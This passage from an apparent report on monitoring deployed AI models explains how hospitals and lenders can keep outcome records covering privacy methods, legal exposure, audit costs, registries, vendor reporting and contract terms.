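A pseudonym is a code that replaces the name or patient number, with the key stored separately. The hospital needs the key to add later outcomes. It should generate the codes at random or with a secret, because if they were made from seven-digit patient numbers with a standard formula, a computer could try all ten million possible numbers within seconds and find the matches. Under the GDPR, the entries remain personal data for an organization that holds the key.

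Pseudonyms don't reduce accuracy if every record links correctly. Suppose 5% of Hospital A's sepsis diagnoses fail to match their alerts because of misspelled names or duplicate patient numbers, and the ledger treats those patients as free of sepsis. The ledger will show 380 real alerts out of 1,350 instead of 400, and the PPV will fall from 30% to 28%. If matches fail more often for people who changed their names, often women after marriage, the model's PPV will seem lower for women.

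Restricted access can make errors harder to find. An analyst who sees only patient codes can't open a patient's chart to check whether an apparent false alarm was a coding mistake. The hospital can let the analyst send the patient's code to a clinician who has the key and can read the chart.

Organizations often hide small counts in reports because a reader might recognize the only two patients of a certain age and ethnicity on a ward. The federal agency that runs Medicare hides counts from 1 to 10 in the data it releases. Hiding one number may not be enough if the report also gives a total. Suppose four wards missed 7, 12, 25 and 31 sepsis cases, and the report hides only the 7. A reader can recover it by subtracting the other three numbers from the total of 75, so the hospital has to hide a second number too. If it hides the 12, readers can work out only that those two wards missed 19 cases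 between them.

Under that rule, a ward with 10 alerts a month would never have a count large enough for a monthly report. Hiding small groups' counts could also conceal the problems the ledger is meant to reveal. The team that monitors the system should therefore work with the real counts and hide small ones only in reports for other readers.

Differential privacy adds random noise to each published result to guarantee that including or excluding any one person's data changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most *e*^ε, where ε is the privacy parameter. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise. For a count in which each person appears at most once, the usual method draws noise from a Laplace distribution with a standard deviation of √2/ε. The table shows the effect on a true count of 12, such as the 12 real alerts on a ward in the earlier example.

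| ε | Maximum effect of one person on probabilities | Standard deviation of the noise | Where a count of 12 would appear 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 times | 14 | −18 to 42 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 times | 2.8 | 6 to 18 |
| 1 | 2.72 times | 1.4 | 9 to 15 |

At ε = 0.1, the noise is typically about as large as the count, and the published number has a 15% chance of being negative. The same noise hardly matters for large totals. It would typically change the PPV for Hospital A's 1,350 alerts by about one percentage point.

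Repeated reports weaken the privacy guarantee. If a patient could appear in all 12 monthly reports and each uses ε = 0.1, the total ε for the year is 1.2. Keeping the total at 0.1 would require 12 times as much noise in each report. For a typical hospital, differential privacy therefore suits occasional published statistics about large groups, but it would make monthly monitoring of a single ward almost useless.

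### Using override records to judge staff

A ledger also contains personal data about staff, such as which nurse dismissed an alert and which loan officer overrode the model. Managers who want to rank staff by their overrides usually have too few per person to do so reliably. If 9 of a loan officer's 12 overrides proved right, the success rate is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 91%. Some officers also get harder cases, which call for more overrides.

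Ranking staff can also damage the record. As with Penda Health's unresolved alerts, people under pressure to lower their numbers may accept wrong advice. They may also choose the listed reason that attracts the fewest questions.

A deployer can reduce these risks by giving staff pseudonyms and reporting overrides by team. It can still compare strict and lenient loan officers, because the comparison only requires knowing which decisions the same person made. It should also tell staff in writing what the ledger is for and who can look up their names. In the EU, the GDPR protects employees too, so a hospital that collects overrides to test its AI can't simply reuse them for discipline. In some countries, including Germany, employee representatives may have a say before the monitoring starts.

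### The ledger as evidence in court

Managers may also worry that a ledger will help someone sue them. In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant records from the other through a process called discovery. If a hospital's analysis showed in January that the model missed most sepsis cases among dialysis patients, and a dialysis patient died in June after the model gave no alert, the family's lawyer would want that analysis.

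The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects analyses that a hospital prepares within a formal safety-evaluation system or for reporting to a patient safety organization, an outside body that collects and studies such reports. With limited exceptions, opposing parties in a lawsuit cannot obtain this material or use it in court. An investigation into why the model missed dialysis patients could qualify if the hospital set it up this way from the start.

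The Act doesn't protect medical records or other information that exists separately from the safety system. A patient's score, test orders and diagnosis would therefore usually remain available to the family's lawyer, even if the hospital also sent copies to a patient safety organization. Reports that a hospital must keep under other laws may not qualify for protection. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), Florida's Supreme Court ruled that the Act did not protect incident reports that state law required. A ledger that staff use every month to set thresholds would be hard to present as confidential safety work. The hospital must also keep any protected analysis confidential, so it can't freely share that analysis with other hospitals or the public.

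Lenders have less protection. The CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction* describes a privilege for voluntary self-tests, such as sending fictitious applicants to a branch. The privilege applies only if the lender corrects any likely violation, and the lender loses it by using the results in its own defense. It expressly excludes statistical analysis of existing loan files, which is most of what a lender would do with a ledger. It also does not apply to lawsuits brought only under state law, where disparate-impact claims are now more likely. A lawyer who commissions the analysis may be able to keep the advice confidential, but not the underlying loan records.

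Not keeping a ledger gives less legal protection than managers might expect, because the charts and payment records exist anyway and an expert for the other side may be able to reconstruct much of the same analysis from them. A ledger can also help the defense by showing why a doctor or loan officer departed from the advice, or how quickly the organization responded to a problem. The greatest legal danger arises when managers learn of a serious failure from the ledger and do nothing.

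Deleting entries on a fixed schedule is normally lawful, but an American organization has to stop deleting relevant records once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. The GDPR also allows organizations to keep data they need for legal claims. A deployer therefore needs a way to exempt particular entries from automatic deletion, and someone with the authority to order the exemption.

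## Who should keep the records, and at what cost

Once a deployer has settled the legal questions, it needs someone to keep the records. It can use its own staff, pool its entries with other deployers, pay an outside assessor, or leave the job to the vendor.

### How many hospitals test their models

Most American hospitals with predictive AI report that they already test it on their own patients. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) uses a national survey that first asked about this in 2023. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) uses the same survey but also counts hospitals that test only some of their models. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025)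 includes hospitals whose models run outside the health-record software, which may be why its figures are lower.

| | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring after introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, all or most models (Huang) | 62.6% | 45% | Not asked |
| 2024, all or most models (Huang) | 70.7% | 56.9% | 58.1% |
| 2024, all or most models (Everson) | 65.6% | 52.9% | 53.3% |
| 2024, at least a few models (Chang) | 82% | 74% | 79% |
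| 2024, "don't know" (Chang) | 15% | 21% | 18% |

Everson and colleagues found that 46.7% of hospitals with predictive models did all three kinds of check on most of their models, while 32.6% did none of the three consistently. Of the hospitals in the second group, 28% were already using generative AI, which is harder to test.

According to Chang and colleagues, local testing was more common at hospitals using the market-leading record software and less common at small, rural, independent and government-owned hospitals. Many of the latter have no predictive AI to test. Only 37% of independent hospitals used it in 2024, compared with 86% of hospitals that belonged to a system.

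These are the hospitals' own answers, usually from the chief information officer, and nobody checked them. About half of hospitals responded. The researchers gave extra weight to the kinds of hospital that responded least, but this can't correct for hospitals that skipped the survey because they had little to report. A hospital could also count one test before launch as an evaluation for accuracy, so the figures do not show how many hospitals keep anything like an outcome ledger. Some respondents seem to have known little about their models. Huang and colleagues report that the share who were unsure where the models came from rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024.

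Robert Califf, then head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), was far more pessimistic. In KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money*, he doubted that even one American health system could validate an algorithm in clinical use. The sepsis audits at Michigan, Tufts and elsewhere show that some can at least measure a model's accuracy. His doubt is more persuasive if validation means showing that a model helps patients, which none of those audits did.

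### What the work costs

There are few published estimates of the work involved. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) gives the most useful one, based on the hours its Stanford team spent auditing two models that predict death within a year. Doctors use such models to choose which patients to ask about their wishes for future care. The audit took 145 hours in primary care, 88 on the cancer wards and 111 in general hospital medicine, an average of 115 hours spread over 8 to 10 months. Repeating it would take about 75 hours, because much of the time went into writing code and drafting presentations that could be reused.

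The researchers asked doctors whether they would be surprised if a given patient died within a year, or within two years in primary care, because waiting to see which patients died would have taken too long. Analysis took 48 hours on average. Where the team had to approach many doctors, sending the requests took about 24 hours and organizing a reward of chocolate took about another 24. The doctors needed about seven hours to answer. A hospital that already stored the outcomes would still have to do the analysis but could avoid most of the other work.

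If staff time costs $100 an hour, the first audit costs $11,500 and each repeat costs $7,500. Repeating the audit for 20 models would take 1,500 hours of staff time a year, or about three-quarters of a full-time job. A large hospital can probably afford that, but a rural hospital with 25 beds may not have anyone with the right skills.

*Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* (Price, 2026) cites a much higher figure, a 2017 estimate of $90,000 to validate a kidney model and build it into one hospital's routine. Much of that may be for installation, which a hospital has to pay for whether or not it keeps records.

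Wang and Wang (2026), in *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment*, looked for cost figures that other hospitals could use and found none. They cite a review of 117 economic evaluations of AI, of which only 28% reported the cost of introducing the system. They also warn against treating saved time as saved money. In three Taiwanese hospitals, an AI tool for nursing handovers saved an estimated 474 to 981 staff hours a month, but a hospital's budget benefits only if it can cut overtime or use those hours for something else. An analyst's salary, by contrast, appears in the budget immediately, so monitoring can look expensive even when it takes far less time than the tool saves.

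Going without monitoring can also do harm, though the harm is harder to see. At UW Health in Wisconsin, the accuracy of diagnosis codes in AI-assisted notes fell from 79% to 35% after a template changed. Wang and Wang report that routine monitoring caught the drop, and that staff then redesigned the template and trained its users. This is a single case and an unusually large drop, but without monitoring the hospital might have gone on using those codes for months.

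### A ledger at each deployer

Researchers usually test a medical model by external validation, which means trying it on patients from outside the place where it was developed. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, argue that a model's passing this test at a few hospitals is weak evidence that it will work at the next one. Researchers often choose test data for their availability rather than their resemblance to the patients the model will serve. Many models also use inputs that reflect how a hospital works as well as how sick its patients are. Youssef and colleagues would want to know how a model could predict readmissions equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, given the differences in patients, care and record-keeping.

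One proposal is that each site test the model on its own past records before launch, then run it silently and compare its output with what happens. The site can use data from the silent period to adjust the model, and should repeat the test periodically for as long as it uses the model. Software companies already work this way.

The paper is a short argument with no new data, but the sepsis results support its main point. The four health systems that tested Epic's second model needed very different thresholds to catch the same share of cases. But Youssef and colleagues go too far when they say local validation gives a "robust" assessment of usefulness and fairness. A hospital that only compares alerts with diagnoses can't tell a false alarm from a case that treatment prevented, and it may have very few patients in the groups it worries about.

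*Beyond One-Time Validation* (Hellmeier, Brosien and colleagues, 2024) turns the idea into a procedure. The hospital retests a model on a fixed schedule, after a specific event such as a safety incident or new equipment, or when continuous monitoring raises an alarm. Scheduled tests are frequent at first and become less so if little changes. The researchers, some of whom work for a company that makes medical AI, acknowledge that the procedure is practical only if the hospital can get confirmed outcomes with reasonable effort, ideally automatically. They also acknowledge that a hospital can test a model and stop using it, but only the manufacturer has the technical access to repair it.

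### A shared registry

A small hospital may see too few cases to learn much from its own records. In the Stanford audit, Epic's end-of-life model flagged 27% of the cancer-ward patients whom doctors considered likely to die within a year, but none of the 13 who were Hispanic men with their race recorded as "other". If the model worked equally well for everyone, a result that bad would occur by chance about 2% of the time in a group of this size. Because Lu and colleagues examined many groups, at least one such result was quite likely even if nothing was wrong. One hospital's finding can't settle the matter, but it is a good reason to check the same group at other hospitals.

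Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues for sharing such results. Most proposals for monitoring medical AI focus on failures. Price would also have hospitals report where a model works especially well and how they fitted it into their routines, so that others can copy them. Price calls it "deeply unhelpful" to treat this information as property to keep secret or license. Hospitals mostly want their tools to work, so they would keep looking for improvements even if competitors could read the results.

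Some of the systems needed to keep these records already exist. The Assess-AI registry compares hospitals' results for radiology AI, and Epic's Cosmos product pools patient records with identifying details removed. Cosmos is open only to Epic customers that contribute their own data, and Price objects to a system in which one company does most of the learning.

Hospitals define outcomes differently. If each hospital in a registry chose its own definition of sepsis, the differences between their results would partly reflect the definitions. The registry can instead set a common definition, and each hospital can store the result under that definition beside the result under its own. For sepsis this may add little work, because a computer can apply several definitions to the same laboratory results and orders. It will add more work where someone has to read the charts twice.

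Even with a common label, a voluntary registry will probably attract hospitals that already test their models. Its averages may then describe large academic centers better than the small hospitals that most need a comparison. Price notes that insurers rarely pay for monitoring and that hospitals gain little by sharing the results. One proposal would have the agency that runs Medicare link payment for AI-assisted care to sharing performance data. The payment should depend on whether a hospital reports, not on how good its results look, because hospitals would otherwise have a new reason to overstate their models' performance.

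### An outside assessor

In 2024, Nigam Shah, John Halamka and Suchi Saria proposed a national network of laboratories that would test medical AI before hospitals use it and monitor it afterwards. Price reports that the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry and health-care group, has recommended something similar. Shah worked on the Stanford audit and is one of Youssef's co-authors, so at least one leading advocate of local testing also sees a role for outsiders.

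A laboratory can employ statisticians whom a small hospital couldn't afford, and it has no reason to defend the purchase of a model it didn't buy. But it can't find out how a model performs at a hospital without that hospital's scores and outcomes. If it tests the model only on patients from elsewhere, the result has the same weaknesses as any external validation.

Payment is also a problem. If vendors pay, the laboratory depends on the companies whose products it grades. FICO similarly paid for the Milliman study of its own credit score. If hospitals pay, the poorest will go without the laboratory's assessments. An assessor may be most useful, and cheapest, in a narrower role. It could visit once a year, reread 50 random cases from the hospital's ledger and report how often it disagrees with the recorded outcomes.

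### Monitoring by the vendor

The remaining option is for the vendor to monitor its system everywhere and report to a regulator, which is broadly the approach of the EU's Article 72 and the FDA's rules on medical devices. Its main advantage is scale. Suppose 100 small hospitals each treat 20 sepsis patients a year. None could judge the model precisely from so few cases, but the vendor could study all 2,000. It could also notice within days that alerts had dropped at every hospital that installed the latest update. Only the vendor can repair the model, so it needs to know about failures anyway.

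However, the vendor can count those 2,000 cases only if the hospitals record outcomes and send them. The vendor also has a stake in the results, and customers usually see only those it chooses to release.

The FDA's experience with manufacturer reporting is discouraging. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions linked to their devices, and Price reports that they submit almost 97% of all device reports. Almost a third of reports arrive late, and most of those are more than six months late. In a study of reports about AI devices from 2010 to 2023, five devices accounted for 98% of the reports, and most problems were described only as "malfunction". Many problems with other devices probably went unreported.

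Better compliance would help only partly, because the FDA's system collects reports of individual incidents, and nobody can calculate a model's sensitivity from those. The FDA asked for public comment in 2025 on how to measure AI performance in actual use, so its approach may change. However, many AI systems in hospitals are outside its authority.

### Deployers' own reasons to hide bad results

Deployers have a stake in the results too. Suppose a hospital's chief information officer persuades the board to sign a five-year contract for a sepsis model with an expected PPV of 15%. After six months, the recorded PPV is 7%. The officer can ask for another quarter of data, suggest a different definition of sepsis or point out that staff are still learning. Each response is reasonable, but together they can delay a decision until the contract ends. The hospital may also have advertised the system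 to patients, and its lawyers may prefer not to have the problem in writing. Self-assessment can also be unintentionally generous, as Penda Health's check of its own system may have been.

Still, a hospital's incentives are more mixed than a vendor's. Its nurses answer the false alarms and its patients suffer from the missed cases, so some people inside the organization will want the truth. Those people should control the record. Whoever keeps it should have had no part in the purchase and should report on fixed dates, whatever the results. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, issued in 2025 by the Joint Commission, the main American hospital accreditor, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), recommends keeping the hospital's governing body informed about AI's uses, outcomes and possible harms. A board that receives the figures directly is harder to stall than a committee chaired by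 the buyer.

An organization also has to make clear who is responsible for keeping the records. In Chang's survey, 74% of hospitals said that several groups were accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and about a quarter named four. Wang and Wang cite interviews with 21 experts who described a "responsibility vacuum" in which monitoring was fragmented and undervalued. This could easily happen in a hospital where four groups are accountable.

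The guidance asks hospitals to report AI-related safety events voluntarily to an independent organization that keeps them anonymous. The Joint Commission and CHAI prefer this to new regulation, which they think could stifle innovation. Anonymity should make hospitals more willing to admit problems, although patients won't learn which hospitals had them. But voluntary reporting has a poor record. Price cites a study in which voluntary reporters supplied only 0.7% of the FDA's device reports. Price's preference for mandatory sharing is more convincing, at least for basic performance figures, because the hospitals with the worst results have the least reason to volunteer them.

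None of the four arrangements works well without the deployer's own records. Registries, assessors and vendors can all analyze outcomes, but the hospital or lender is normally the one that can link the advice to the decision and the outcome. It makes sense for the deployer to keep the records, a registry to compare them with those of other deployers, an outsider to recheck a sample, and the vendor to fix the problems they find.

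### A minimum version for a small organization

A small organization does not need every field and method described so far. The Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to scale monitoring to their setting, start with tools that influence clinical decisions, and use existing quality or patient-safety teams where possible. For many small hospitals, that means starting with one system.

Suppose a hospital with 3,000 stays a year uses a sepsis model that flags 300 of them. The hospital chooses one outcome, sepsis under a single written definition, and a few strata, such as age over 70, the ward or emergency department, and dialysis. It stores every score automatically. Staff don't have time to read all 3,000 charts, so they read a sample.

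A purely random sample would waste most of the effort, because very few unflagged patients have sepsis. The hospital can narrow the search if its definition of sepsis requires orders for both a blood culture and antibiotics. Suppose 160 of the 2,700 unflagged patients had both. Each month, a computer picks a random half of the flagged stays and a random half of the unflagged stays with both orders. A clinician reads those charts without knowing which patients the model flagged.

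| | Stays in a year | Charts read | Sepsis found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 150 | 22 |
| Not flagged, both orders | 160 | 80 | 8 |
| Not flagged, other | 2,540 | 0 | None possible under the definition |

The PPV is 22 of 150, or 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 21%. Because the hospital read the same share of both groups, it can calculate sensitivity directly as 22 of 30, or 73%, with an interval of about 56% to 86%. This estimate is imprecise, but it would be enough to detect a model that misses most cases. The hospital will learn little from the strata in the first year, but it should record them anyway because it can combine several years or contribute them to a registry.

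*Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* reports that clinicians took a median of 9.4 minutes to extract information from a patient's record by hand and 3.6 minutes with AI assistance. At those speeds, reviewing 230 charts a year would take about 36 hours by hand or 14 with AI, though sepsis charts may take longer than those in the study. If the hospital reviews the charts by hand and spends the same amount of time on sampling, calculations and reports, the total is about 72 hours, close to the Stanford estimate for a repeat audit. The hospital should also decide in advance which results would lead it to act. For example, it could raise the alert threshold if fewer than one alert in ten is real.

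A credit union can do this more cheaply because its payment system already records who fell behind. It can include every loan instead of a sample and use a single outcome, such as 90 days late within 24 months. A spreadsheet with the score, model version, decision, reason for any override and outcome would be enough to start, with loans grouped by branch and by whether the borrower is a first-time borrower. The spreadsheet should also include declined applicants, with their outcomes marked as unknown.

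### What the contract should secure

Even this small version can fail if the vendor controls the data. The best time to prevent that is before signing the contract, while the vendor still wants the sale.

| Term | What the contract should provide |
|---|---|
| Data access | Every score, including those below the threshold, with its time and model version, in a format the deployer can export without an extra fee |
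| Version notices | Written notice before any change to the model, its inputs or its default threshold, with time to test the new version |
| Freedom to publish | The right to share results with other customers, registries, regulators and the public; the vendor may check a draft for trade secrets but not block the findings |
| Exit | A full copy of the records when the contract ends, and the vendor's help during the changeover |

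Joint Commission and CHAI cover part of this list. They suggest that agreements address rights to a model's outputs and to local performance data, and they want vendors to tell hospitals about model changes. They also recommend a right to audit the vendor, but only for compliance with the agreement on data use. A hospital that wants to examine the model's performance should ask for that right separately. Their suggested terms don't include a right to publish. Without that right, a hospital that finds a serious flaw might be unable to warn the vendor's other customers.

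The exit term matters because organizations often use a system only briefly. Wang and Wang describe a government hospital in Southeast Asia that launched a chatbot in December 2023 and withdrew it in February 2025, after low use and overlap with other systems. A lender that changed vendors after 14 months would still be waiting for most of its two-year outcomes, and could not use those outcomes without the old scores.

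A small buyer may have little power to change a standard contract. It can negotiate jointly with other customers, or ask for the terms a larger hospital has obtained. If it can win only one concession, it should choose access to all the scores, because it can't recreate scores that the vendor withholds. It can detect some unannounced updates itself, and it can seek permission to publish later.
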